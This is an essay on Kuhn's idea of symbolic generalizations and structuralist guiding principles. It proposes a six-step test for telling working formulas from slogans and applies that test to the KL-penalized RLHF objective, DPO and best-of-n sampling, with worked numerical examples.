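# Candidate laws in AI alignment research, and how to tell a working formula from a slogan

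## What Kuhn meant by a symbolic generalization

AI alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that do what their designers and users want, and how such systems go wrong. They cite a number of general statements as if they were laws, such as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it, and the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Only some of these statements come with mathematics. A physics student can take a law such as f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), rewrite it for the problem at hand and calculate an answer. Whether anything in alignment research works like that is an open question, and alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a historian and philosopher of science who also described in some detail how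 physicists use f = ma.

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made "paradigm" a common word but used it loosely, in at least twenty-two ways by one reader's count. In his *Postscript* to the second edition, Kuhn (1969) introduced the term "disciplinary matrix" for everything that members of a specialty share and that explains why they understand each other so easily. He described four kinds of component. *Symbolic generalizations* are expressions that the members use without question and can readily put in logical or mathematical form. *Models* range from preferred analogies (gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls) to beliefs about what exists (heat is the motion of a body's parts). *Values* are standards such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency, which scientists share but apply differently. For example, Einstein found an inconsistency in the old quantum theory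 intolerable, while Bohr expected it to be resolved in time. *Exemplars* are concrete solved problems, such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum, from which students learn how to work in the field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* differs slightly, placing exemplars beside the matrix rather than inside it as Kuhn did.

Some symbolic generalizations are written in symbols, such as f = ma or Ohm's law, I = V/R, which relates the current through a conductor to the voltage across it and its resistance. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), Kuhn also counted statements that scientists usually put in words, such as "action equals reaction", "all cells come from cells" and the chemists' rule that compounds have fixed proportions by weight. He did not think every science needs symbolic generalizations. Taxonomy, the classification of organisms, seems to manage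 with few or perhaps none, since a botanist can learn to recognize plants from labelled specimens in a herbarium. But Kuhn saw no reason to doubt the common impression that a science grows more powerful as it gains more symbolic generalizations, because they give scientists a place to apply logic and mathematics.

When Kuhn wrote that physicists share f = ma, he meant only that none of them will object if a colleague writes down those four symbols and manipulates them by the rules of algebra to produce another string of symbols. They could still disagree about what counts as a force. Kuhn remarked that a linguist who recorded physicists uttering the formula without dispute would have learned very little about what it means to them or how they connect it with anything in a laboratory.

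### How f = ma changes from problem to problem

Kuhn observed that f = ma, unlike an expression in pure mathematics, changes form from one problem to another. A proof uses a + b = b + a either as it stands or in a version that follows from it by substituting equals for equals. Kuhn called f = ma a law-sketch or law-schema, and in the 1974 essay he counted such formulas among the "schematic forms whose detailed symbolic expression varies from one application to the next". *Guiding Principles and Special Laws* (Díez and Moulines 2022) opens with that passage, which goes through three textbook problems.

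Take a stone that someone drops from a height. The only force that counts is its weight, mg, where m is its mass and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Its acceleration is the second derivative, with respect to time, of the distance s that it has fallen. So f = ma becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

The mass cancels, two integrations give s = ½gt², and a stone that starts 20 metres up lands after about two seconds.

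A pendulum is a weight on a string of length l. Gravity still pulls with mg, but the string holds the weight to an arc, so only the part of the pull that lies along the arc changes its speed. If θ is the angle from the vertical, that part is mg sin θ. It always points back toward the bottom of the swing, hence the minus sign:

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

For small swings, sin θ is close to θ, and the solution is a steady oscillation with a period of 2π√(l/g), about two seconds for a one-metre string. Nobody could derive the pendulum's equation from the falling stone's by algebra alone, because doing so also requires knowing that the pendulum's weight hangs from a string.

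For the coupled oscillators, picture two masses, each on a spring of its own, with a further spring joining them. Now f = ma turns into two equations. The one for mass 1 is

m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(d + s₂ − s₁)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the displacements of the two masses, k₁ is the stiffness of the first mass's own spring, k₂ is the stiffness of the spring joining the masses, and d is a constant that depends on how far apart the masses are. Because s₂ appears in the equation for mass 1, a physicist has to solve the two equations together. Kuhn added that the equations for a gyroscope look even less like f = ma.

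A physicist can't integrate f = ma as written, because f stands for an unspecified force. The physicist must first replace f with an expression for a particular force, such as the weight, the part of the weight that lies along an arc, or the pull of two springs. Kuhn therefore concluded that scientists apply logic and mathematics only to special versions of the formula, never to the formula they share. He also thought that a theory connects to the world at the start of a calculation, because a physicist who chooses a version of f = ma has already taken a view about which forces are present. Philosophers of his day mostly looked for that connection at the end, where someone compares the calculated number with a meter reading.

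Kuhn gave two reasons why f = ma is more than shorthand for a long list of special versions. Physicists would still need to know which version fits which problem, and that would itself be knowledge about nature. The list would also always be too short, because physicists who face a new problem can often agree on the right equation even though none of them has seen it before.

Kuhn thought that people learn to apply a symbolic generalization to a new problem by seeing how it resembles old ones. Physics students regularly report that they read a chapter and understood it, but could not do the problems at the end. They nearly always have trouble setting up the equation, and the trouble goes away when they see the problem as like one they have already done. Kuhn found the same pattern in the history of mechanics. Galileo discovered that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to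 climb to the same height on another, and learned to see this as like the swing of a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens treated a swinging solid body as many of Galileo's pendulums joined together, and imagined releasing the bonds between them in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a hole in a tank by treating the particles of water as Huygens had treated his pendulums. All three solutions use the same law, "actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn wrote that those words are "virtually impotent" by themselves, since a person who knew them but none of the problems would not know how to apply them.

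Exemplars play a larger part in science than the word "example" suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, researchers use them to find new puzzles and methods for solving those puzzles, and judge a proposed solution by how well it compares with the exemplars.

### Ohm's law as a tautology and as a claim

Kuhn expected that philosophers could easily enough replace this partly unspoken skill with explicit rules tying each symbol to a measurement. But he worried that several sets of rules would fit everything physicists had done so far and then give different results in the next case. He used Ohm's law to illustrate the problem.

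Suppose physicists measure voltage with an electrometer and current with a galvanometer, but don't yet have a rule for determining resistance. If they define resistance as voltage divided by current, I = V/R is a tautology, because substituting V/I for R gives I = I. If they instead measure resistance with a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that finds an unknown resistance by balancing it against known ones, then all three quantities are measured separately, and I = V/R is a claim about nature that could be false.

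At ordinary voltages, the quotient and the bridge give the same resistance. Suppose a skilled experimenter goes to higher voltages than anyone has reached before, and the ratio of voltage to current begins to change. A wire that passes 2 amperes at 10 volts, a ratio of 5 ohms, passes 160 amperes at 1,000 volts, a ratio of 6.25 ohms. If the bridge still shows 5 ohms, a physicist who trusts it expected 200 amperes and has found a deviation from Ohm's law. A physicist who uses the quotient could never find such a deviation, because she defines resistance as the ratio. For her, the wire's resistance is 6.25 ohms at that voltage, and the discovery is that resistance changes with voltage. The two physicists will go on to do different experiments, even though they have the same readings.

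Kuhn wrote in the *Postscript* that most symbolic generalizations work partly as laws and partly as definitions of their own symbols, and that the balance between the two shifts over time. The Joule–Lenz law, H = RI², which gives the heat that a current produces, is closer to a pure law. When it appeared, physicists already knew what they meant by heat, resistance and current, and they learned from it how the three are related. Ohm's law, by contrast, required them to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and Kuhn thought this was why they resisted it so strongly. The mix of law and definition matters most when evidence counts against a generalization, because scientists can often correct a law piece by piece, but a definition has nothing in it to correct.

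### Guiding principles and special laws

Kuhn never fully explained how a schema is related to its special versions. In the 1970s, philosophers of the structuralist school, who reconstruct scientific theories in the language of set theory, began to work on that question. Kuhn (1976) welcomed their early work enthusiastically in *Theory-Change as Structure-Change*, seeing a "remarkable resemblance" to a map he had sketched himself. Díez and Moulines, who belong to this school, call the formula at the top of a theory its guiding principle and the versions beneath it special laws. They state the guiding principle of classical mechanics roughly like this: for any particle at any time, there are some forces whose sum equals the particle's mass times its acceleration. A physicist who accepts this principle has agreed to look for forces, but she can't yet tell from it which ones she will find.

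She gets from the principle to a special law by *specialization*, which means filling in what the principle leaves open. The special law cannot be deduced from the principle alone. To get from f = ma to mg = m d²s/dt², somebody has to add that the force on a falling stone is mg. Díez and Moulines hold that one cannot deduce the principle from its special laws either. Other theories have the same structure. In thermodynamics the guiding principle is S = S(U, V, N), meaning that the entropy of a system in equilibrium is some function of its internal energy, its volume and the amounts of the substances in it. An ideal gas and a van der Waals gas have different functions. In quantum mechanics the Schrödinger equation contains a term, the Hamiltonian, that physicists write anew for each kind of system. A guiding principle need not even appear in the textbooks. Díez and Moulines think natural selection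 is one that biologists mostly leave implicit.

On its own, a guiding principle hardly limits what anyone will observe. Any path satisfies Newton's f = ma, because one can measure the acceleration, multiply it by the mass and call the product the force. Observations can contradict the principle only once a special law has fixed the force in advance. So when a prediction fails, physicists blame the special law or some fact they left out, and they keep f = ma. Uranus strayed from its calculated path, and the discovery of Neptune explained why. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the calculations, and some nineteenth-century physicists tried small changes to the law of gravitation, as Alexis Clairaut had done a century earlier for the moon's orbit. Nobody accused any of them of overthrowing mechanics, since they were changing only a special law. No repair worked for Mercury, and the anomaly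 remained until general relativity explained it.

Physicists dealt with light differently. Newton and his immediate followers had hoped to treat it as a mechanical phenomenon. Reflection and refraction could be made to fit, but diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, could not. Physicists eventually decided that light had never been a matter for mechanics. They excluded reflection and refraction along with diffraction, because the three plainly belong together, and did not count the loss against f = ma. They could not do the same with Mercury, because the planets were the theory's prime successes and nobody could exclude one planet and keep the rest. Researchers can therefore exclude a marginal case from a theory, but not one that closely resembles the field's exemplars, the cases that established the theory.

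Karl Popper thought scientists had a duty to try to refute their own theories, and he pitied the ordinary researcher in Kuhn's account as a victim of indoctrination. Díez and Moulines answer that Popper failed to distinguish having to change something from having to change the formula at the top. After a failed prediction, physicists logically must change something, because the whole collection of laws cannot stand as it was, but they need not change that formula. They give it up when they lose faith that it will ever lead them to an acceptable special law.

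The principle depends on which force laws count as "acceptable". Díez and Moulines concede that physicists could have made diffraction fit mechanics if they had accepted any force law, however contrived. Physicists accepted only laws that were similar enough to the ones they already had, and no general rule fixes how similar a law must be. A guiding principle is worth having only because its users reject most of the available ways of saving it. The formula doesn't show this restraint, so one has to look at what its users do.

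For the same reason, Díez and Moulines give no definition of a guiding principle, only a list of symptoms. A guiding principle connects all or nearly all of the theory's basic concepts. Observation cannot refute it in isolation. A formal statement of it often begins with "there is" or "there are". Scientists try to apply it to every case they want the theory to cover, and it helps to fix what the theory's terms mean. A law can have one of these symptoms without another. The law of gravitation connects the basic concepts of mechanics just as f = ma does, but physicists don't need it to study a mass on a spring, so it is a special law.

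### Terms from machine learning

The formulas of alignment research use a small vocabulary, much of it from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) defines the main terms. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. It is written π(y|x), the probability of action y in state x. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response, so a model that answers a question "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise has the policy (0.9, 0.1) for that prompt. A *reward function* r(x, y) gives each action in each state a number, higher for better.

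*Expected utility* comes from decision theory, where utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If "yes" has a utility of 10 and "no" has a utility of 0, the policy (0.9, 0.1) has an expected utility of 9. Expected reward is the same sum with rewards in place of utilities.

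A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models choice over time with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the second. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. In some versions, the reward depends on the state alone. Many methods for training language models drop the time dimension and treat each prompt as a separate problem.

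A *proxy* is a quantity that someone optimizes in place of the one they want. The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the quantity it stands in for the gold reward, which encodes people's true preferences and which nobody observes directly.

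*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert gives the usual formula, a sum over all possible outcomes:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a model starts out undecided between two answers, at (0.5, 0.5), and training moves it to (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the model had not changed and 0.69 if the model had moved to (1, 0). The order of the two distributions matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With (0.5, 0.5) as P and (0.9, 0.1) as Q, the result is 0.51. In RLHF, P is normally the trained policy and Q the starting policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* caps this divergence and treats the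 cap as a limit on *optimization pressure*, meaning how far training may move the model from its starting point in pursuit of the proxy.

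## A test for telling a working schema from a slogan

Kuhn and the structuralists described formulas that scientists already used successfully, but they did not offer a procedure for deciding whether a new formula belongs among them. The six-step test below combines their observations into such a procedure.

1. Write the claim with symbols and quantifiers (the phrases "for every" and "there is").
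2. Say how to measure each symbol, and check that the claim has not become true by definition.
3. Specialize the claim to two unlike cases and see whether its form changes.
4. Derive a result that nobody put in.
5. Compare the result with observation, and note what people blame if the two disagree.
6. Check whether people other than the claim's authors specialize it, or only cite it.

### What can go wrong at each step

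A claim stated in words can pass step 1, because Kuhn asked only that scientists could readily put it in a form such as "for every x, y and z". "All cells come from cells" becomes "for every cell x there is a cell y such that x came from y". The judge has to choose the quantifiers and their order. Swapping the quantifiers here gives "there is a cell y from which every cell x came", a much stronger claim that all cells share a single ancestor.

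The usual error is adding symbols the argument doesn't need. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) borrows the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for papers that tangle formal and informal claims. One of its authors recalls an experienced postdoc saying, early in the author's PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not defending it. Some papers also contain theorems that lend authority to experimental results without supporting the main claims. A judge can test whether symbols are decorative by deleting them and checking whether the argument holds just as well.

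At step 2 the judge chooses how to measure each symbol and then has to stick to that choice, since Ohm's law is a tautology under one way of measuring resistance and a finding under another. Otherwise, people may adjust a definition each time a counterexample turns up. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) studied how this happened to a formula about polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2) but fails for a square picture frame with mitred corners (16 − 32 + 16 = 0). Excluding solids with holes removes this counterexample, but it also excludes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, for which the formula holds (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). If people keep excluding counterexamples, they end up with only the polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2, and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's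 *Imre Lakatos*, "an empty tautology threatens".

Step 3 requires two cases that differ in more than their numbers. Putting a kettle's resistance into H = RI², and then a toaster's, does not specialize the formula, because only the value of R changes. The judge must decide how different the cases should be. A good rule is that each should require knowledge that the other does not, as the pendulum in mechanics requires knowledge of its string.

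A vague claim can appear to pass this step because its words mean something different in each case. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*, call one version of this "theory stretching", which means reading an ambiguous claim more broadly so that it covers data outside its original scope. They think it is particularly harmful when researchers make different claims in different papers under the same label. Theory stretching can look much like specialization, since both vary the details and keep the general statement, but a physicist who specializes f = ma writes down what she substitutes for f, so her colleagues can object to it.

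Edmond Halley carried out step 4 with a comet. He had observed part of its path, used Newton's mechanics to calculate the long ellipse it was following, and predicted when it would return. Neither the observations nor the mechanics gave that date on its own, and the comet came back when and where he had predicted.

A valid proof is not enough for step 4, because it only shows that the theorem is true if the axioms are. Somebody who wants a particular conclusion can look for axioms that yield it. The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, criticizes economic models whose assumptions have only a dubious connection with the real world but whose conclusions people apply to the economy anyway. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, highlights Pfleiderer's phrase for choosing assumptions to get a desired result, "theoretical cherry picking". The judge has to decide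 which assumptions a person would have made without knowing where they led. One check is to replace a doubtful assumption with an equally plausible one. If the conclusion no longer follows, it depended on the original assumption.

At step 5 the judge asks what people changed after a prediction failed, and whether the change led to anything new. Blaming the special law or a missing fact is normal. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Lakatos thought Marxists' explanations had led to nothing new. They had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized society, and when it came in Russia they explained why afterwards, without making any surprising predictions that came true.

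It can also be hard to notice when a claim has been fitted to the results afterwards. Frankenhuis and colleagues imagine a researcher who claims that people in neighbourhoods with variable resources act more impulsively. The data support this for resources that fluctuate over time, but not for resources that differ from block to block. Narrowing the claim openly would be fine, but if the researcher says it was about fluctuation over time all along, the evidence looks much stronger than it is. They suggest that researchers commit, before a study, to which outcomes will count for the claim and which against it.

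Citation counts are a poor guide at step 6. An ambiguous theory seems to fit many findings, so it may attract more citations than a precise one. Frankenhuis and colleagues argue that journals, funders and universities that want impact therefore have reasons to reward ambiguity, even if everyone acts in good faith. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* notes that some papers refer in passing to theorems of doubtful relevance. The judge therefore has to read the citing papers and look for a version of the formula that someone other than its original authors wrote, and for a calculation that uses that version.

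A few such papers may be enough, because Kuhn thought that a scientific specialty typically has perhaps a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer. The users also don't have to agree about what the formula ultimately describes. Kuhn points out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all worked with constant proportions and combining weights, even though some of them disagreed vehemently about whether atoms existed.

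### Five verdicts

A *slogan* is a general statement that people repeat and cite but nobody uses to derive results for particular cases. It usually stops at step 3, sometimes earlier.

A *taxonomy* sorts cases into named kinds. It has no formula to specialize, but it can contain a good deal of knowledge. Kuhn described a boy, Johnny, whose father teaches him to tell swans, geese and ducks apart at a zoo, just by pointing at birds and correcting his mistakes. By the end of the afternoon Johnny sorts them as well as his father does, though he may be unable to state a rule for it. He has also learned, perhaps, that geese bite, and certainly that no bird is halfway between a swan and a goose.

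A *theorem with fixed premises* is a proved result that holds wherever its premises do and has no blanks for a user to fill in. It passes step 1 easily and may pass step 4, but it fails step 3 because a case that breaks a premise needs a new theorem. An example is the polyhedron formula, once mathematicians have settled which solids it covers.

A *fitted regularity* is a formula whose shape and constants came from measurements. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light fit the formula

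λ = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

For n = 3 this gives 656 nanometres (red), and for n = 4 it gives 486 (blue-green). Both agree closely with measurement. But Balmer had no premises from which to derive the formula, so he couldn't use it to work out a formula for another element. A fitted regularity can do very well at step 5 if it predicts measurements that nobody used to fit it. It still lacks a derivation at step 4, and at step 3 it usually can't be extended to unlike cases without fitting it again.

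A *working schema* passes all six steps. People who did not invent it fill in its blanks for new kinds of cases and derive results. When a result is wrong, they usually blame how they filled in the blanks rather than the schema.

These five verdicts are not ranked from worst to best. A guiding principle predicts nothing by itself, whereas Balmer's formula gives a wavelength by simple arithmetic. An engineer who needs a number is better off with a fitted regularity than with a schema that nobody has specialized to her problem. A theorem gives certainty under its premises, which no schema can. A schema's advantage is that it gives people a way to start on unsolved problems. More than one verdict can also apply to the same result, since a proved theorem or a fitted formula may turn out to be a special law of some schema.

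### Natural selection passes without an equation

Charles Darwin's theory is useful for trying out the test because its guiding principle is stated in words. Díez and Moulines put it roughly this way: an inheritable trait becomes more likely to spread in an environment if it helps with some function or behaviour that leads to greater reproductive success. Step 1 is then straightforward, since "for every trait and environment" goes at the front and "there is a function" goes further in.

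Critics have attacked step 2. Karl Popper once called the theory unfalsifiable, though he later modified his view. In 2010, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that it reduces to "a banal truth": if a kind of creature flourishes somewhere, something about the creature or the place must be responsible. Díez and Moulines reply that the general principle is no emptier than f = ma, and that both become testable through their special versions. The reply seems right, provided that biologists measure a trait's usefulness separately from its spread, because the critics would be right if "useful" just meant "spreading". Biologists can do this by, for example, counting how many slow and fast zebras lions catch before looking at the next generation.

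For step 3, Díez and Moulines set out four explanations. Long necks spread among giraffes that can get food only from tall trees. Speed spreads among zebras that run from lions. Dark wings spread among moths after pollution darkens the tree trunks they rest on. Parents come to have sons and daughters in about equal numbers. No premise appears in all four explanations, and a person who knew only about the giraffes would have to learn about camouflage to explain the moths.

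The sex ratio also satisfies step 4. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, mating is random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If the population produces 600 young, each male fathers six on average and each female bears three, because every offspring has one father and one mother. A parent with ten sons can expect 60 grandchildren, and a parent with ten daughters only 30. An inherited tendency to have sons will therefore spread until males are no longer scarcer than females. If males became more common than females, a tendency to have daughters would spread instead. Equal numbers are not among the premises. If a son takes twice the resources to raise that a daughter does, the same reasoning leads to one male for every two females, since at that ratio a son brings twice as many grandchildren for twice the resources.

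Natural selection is weakest at step 5. If long necks failed to spread, biologists could look for something they had left out, such as a predator that catches long-necked giraffes more easily. They could also decide that the trait was never an adaptation but a result of genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a trait is. They eventually did this with one case in cheetahs, much as physicists removed light from mechanics. Both responses are legitimate, but they make it easy to invent explanations afterwards, especially as nobody can predict mutations or most changes in the environment. Even so, biologists have made successful predictions, for example that viruses would become resistant to drugs.

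The theory easily passes step 6. The biologist R. A. Fisher made the argument about sex ratios famous in 1930, nearly fifty years after Darwin died. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton dropped the premise of random mating and worked out that where brothers compete for mates, mothers do best by having mostly daughters. Natural selection is therefore a working schema, with some reservations about step 5.

### "Power corrupts" stops at step 3

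The English historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. At step 1 this might become "for every person, more power makes more corruption likely". Step 2 is possible but takes some care, because if corruption means the abuse of power, then people without power cannot be corrupt, and part of the claim is true by definition. One could instead measure a mayor's power by the budget she controls and her corruption by the share of it she steals.

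The claim can be applied to two unlike cases, a mayor and the editor of a scientific journal. For the mayor, it becomes "the more power the mayor has, the more likely she is to be corrupt". For the editor, it is the same sentence with a different noun. The claim has nothing corresponding to f, a blank that somebody could fill in only by knowing how city contracts or journals work.

An economist could model the mayor's choice. Suppose someone offers her a bribe of $10,000, and the fine for taking it is $50,000. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the expected fine is $5,000, and a mayor who cares only about money takes the bribe. At 30 percent, the expected fine is $15,000 and she refuses. But this model is a special case of expected utility, and the maxim contributed nothing to it. The model also suggests that a powerful mayor whom auditors watch closely could be more honest than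 a minor official whom nobody watches. A defender of the maxim might answer that a mayor under such supervision doesn't have real power, but that would narrow the claim after seeing the result.

"Power corrupts" is therefore a slogan, which means only that nobody can calculate with it. It may still be true, and it may be good advice for people who write constitutions.

### Objections to the test

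Kuhn might have disliked this use of his work. He was describing mature sciences, mainly physics, and did not set a test for other fields to pass. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he discussed what he called proto-sciences, such as chemistry and the study of electricity before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his own time. He wrote that he had no therapy for turning them into sciences and did not think there was one. He added that social scientists who hoped to improve their field's standing by first legislating agreement on fundamentals, and then turning to puzzles, had badly misunderstood him.

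The test is meant to judge formulas, which is a smaller task than reforming a field, so the objection doesn't defeat it. A field would be foolish to adopt formulas just to pass, and a field with one working schema could still be immature in every other respect. In the same essay, Kuhn gives four conditions for a mature field. First, it makes concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. Second, those predictions consistently succeed for some interesting part of that range. Ptolemy's astronomy met this condition because it always gave the positions of the planets within known limits of error. Astrologers, with a couple of exceptions such as the tides, could not say in advance which of their predictions would come true. Third, a theory must justify the methods of prediction, explain why their success is limited and suggest how to improve them. Fourth, improving them must be difficult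 enough to need talent. These conditions apply to whole fields, but they overlap heavily with steps 4 and 5.

Another objection is that the test is unfair to young fields, whose formulas may pass it later. Balmer's formula gives this some support. It was a fitted regularity for 28 years before Niels Bohr derived it from his model of the atom in 1913, and Kuhn, in the same essay, rebuked Lakatos for thinking that the formula had been irrelevant to the model's development. Lakatos held that being scientific is a matter of degree and changes over time, and that a declining research programme can recover. Frankenhuis and colleagues also accept that vagueness may be unavoidable when researchers first explore a subject, and would be content at that stage if the researchers admitted it.

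A verdict should therefore include its date and the step where the claim stopped, so that a later judge can tell whether the claim has got any further. Beyond that, the complaint doesn't help any particular formula, since "Power corrupts" might also pass one day, though it hasn't in well over a century. A young formula has a better case if people have recently taken it past a step where it used to stop, for example by finding premises for a result they had previously only fitted to data.

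## Reward minus divergence: a formula alignment researchers derive from

Developers who train a language model on human feedback want it to score well with the reward model without moving too far from the model they started with. They therefore look for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward of the responses that the policy π generates, π₀ is the starting policy, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this penalty as a standard part of RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and a model trained only to maximize reward can end up giving the same few high-scoring answers.

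### Solving for the best policy

The objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, so that x can be left out, and write both terms as sums over the possible responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Taking −β outside gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). That last product would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by Z:

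π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a model answers a prompt well half the time and badly half the time. A good answer earns a reward of 1, a bad one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The good answer's weight is 0.5 × e², or 3.69, and the bad answer's is 0.5. Z is their sum, 4.19, so π* gives the good answer with probability 3.69/4.19, or 0.88. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.33 nats, so J is 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33, about 0.72. Leaving the model unchanged would give a J of 0.5, and making it answer well every time would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.65. With β at 2, the probability of a good answer under π* would be 0.62, and with β at 0.1, a good answer would be almost certain.

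Training multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward/β). Two responses with the same reward therefore keep their starting odds, and a response that π₀ never gives still has zero probability after training, however high its reward. Small differences in reward can have large effects when β is small. If answers from two political perspectives start out equally common and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, that perspective gets 88 percent of the answers at β = 0.1 and 98 percent at β = 0.05. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses the last form of J above to study this loss of diversity. It implies that a developer who fixes how often each perspective should appear should change only those frequencies and keep the proportions that π* gives to responses within each perspective.

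### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

In the two-response case, the good answer's reward is 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.5 × ln 4.19 = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1, as it should be. For a real language model, nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response.

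They got rid of Z by adding a premise about people. The Bradley–Terry model holds that someone choosing between two responses prefers the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Only the difference between the rewards counts, and β log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The probability that a person prefers response w to response l is then

σ(β log(π*(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π*(l)/π₀(l)))

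Every term in this expression is a probability that a language model can compute, so developers can train the model directly on people's choices, adjusting π until the expression fits those choices as well as possible. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. If people prefer the good answer 73 percent of the time, as rewards of 1 and 0 imply, the best fit at β = 0.5 is again the policy (0.88, 0.12).

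In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the usual reinforcement learning method, and did as well or better at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

### Training as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same solution, π*, as a Bayesian posterior, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the relative strength of the evidence. In the two-response case, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the evidence favours the good answer by 7.39 to 1, so the good answer's probability is again 0.88.

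They use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A user who asked for a poem would get the same poem every time. With the penalty, training updates a varied distribution instead of searching for a single best response.

The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot must never curse, the target gives zero probability to responses that contain a curse and keeps the relative odds of the rest. Developers can train toward that target, or sample from π₀ and discard every response that contains a curse. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the equivalence to imitate reinforcement learning in black-box agents, whose weights researchers can't change. *Conditioning Predictive Models*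 (2023) uses the equivalence to reason about safety, treating β as a setting for how firmly the model takes the reward as true.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also draw n responses from π₀ and keep the one with the highest reward. To find how far this moves the policy, rank the responses by reward and let u be the fraction of π₀'s responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore log n + (n − 1)(−1/n), or

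log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, about 1.84 nats.

Many papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. The derivation of the exact formula assumes that the n responses rarely include repeats, which earlier work had not stated. Repeats are common when there are only two equally likely responses. The best of 16 is then almost always the good response, and the true divergence is about 0.69 nats, the limit as n grows. The best of three is the good response with probability 0.875, which is the same policy as π* with β at about 0.51.

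### What researchers fill in

The general form is a score minus a penalty for moving away from some anchor. Researchers have changed nearly every part of it. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the preference model with one for rankings of several answers, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds the case where people have no preference.

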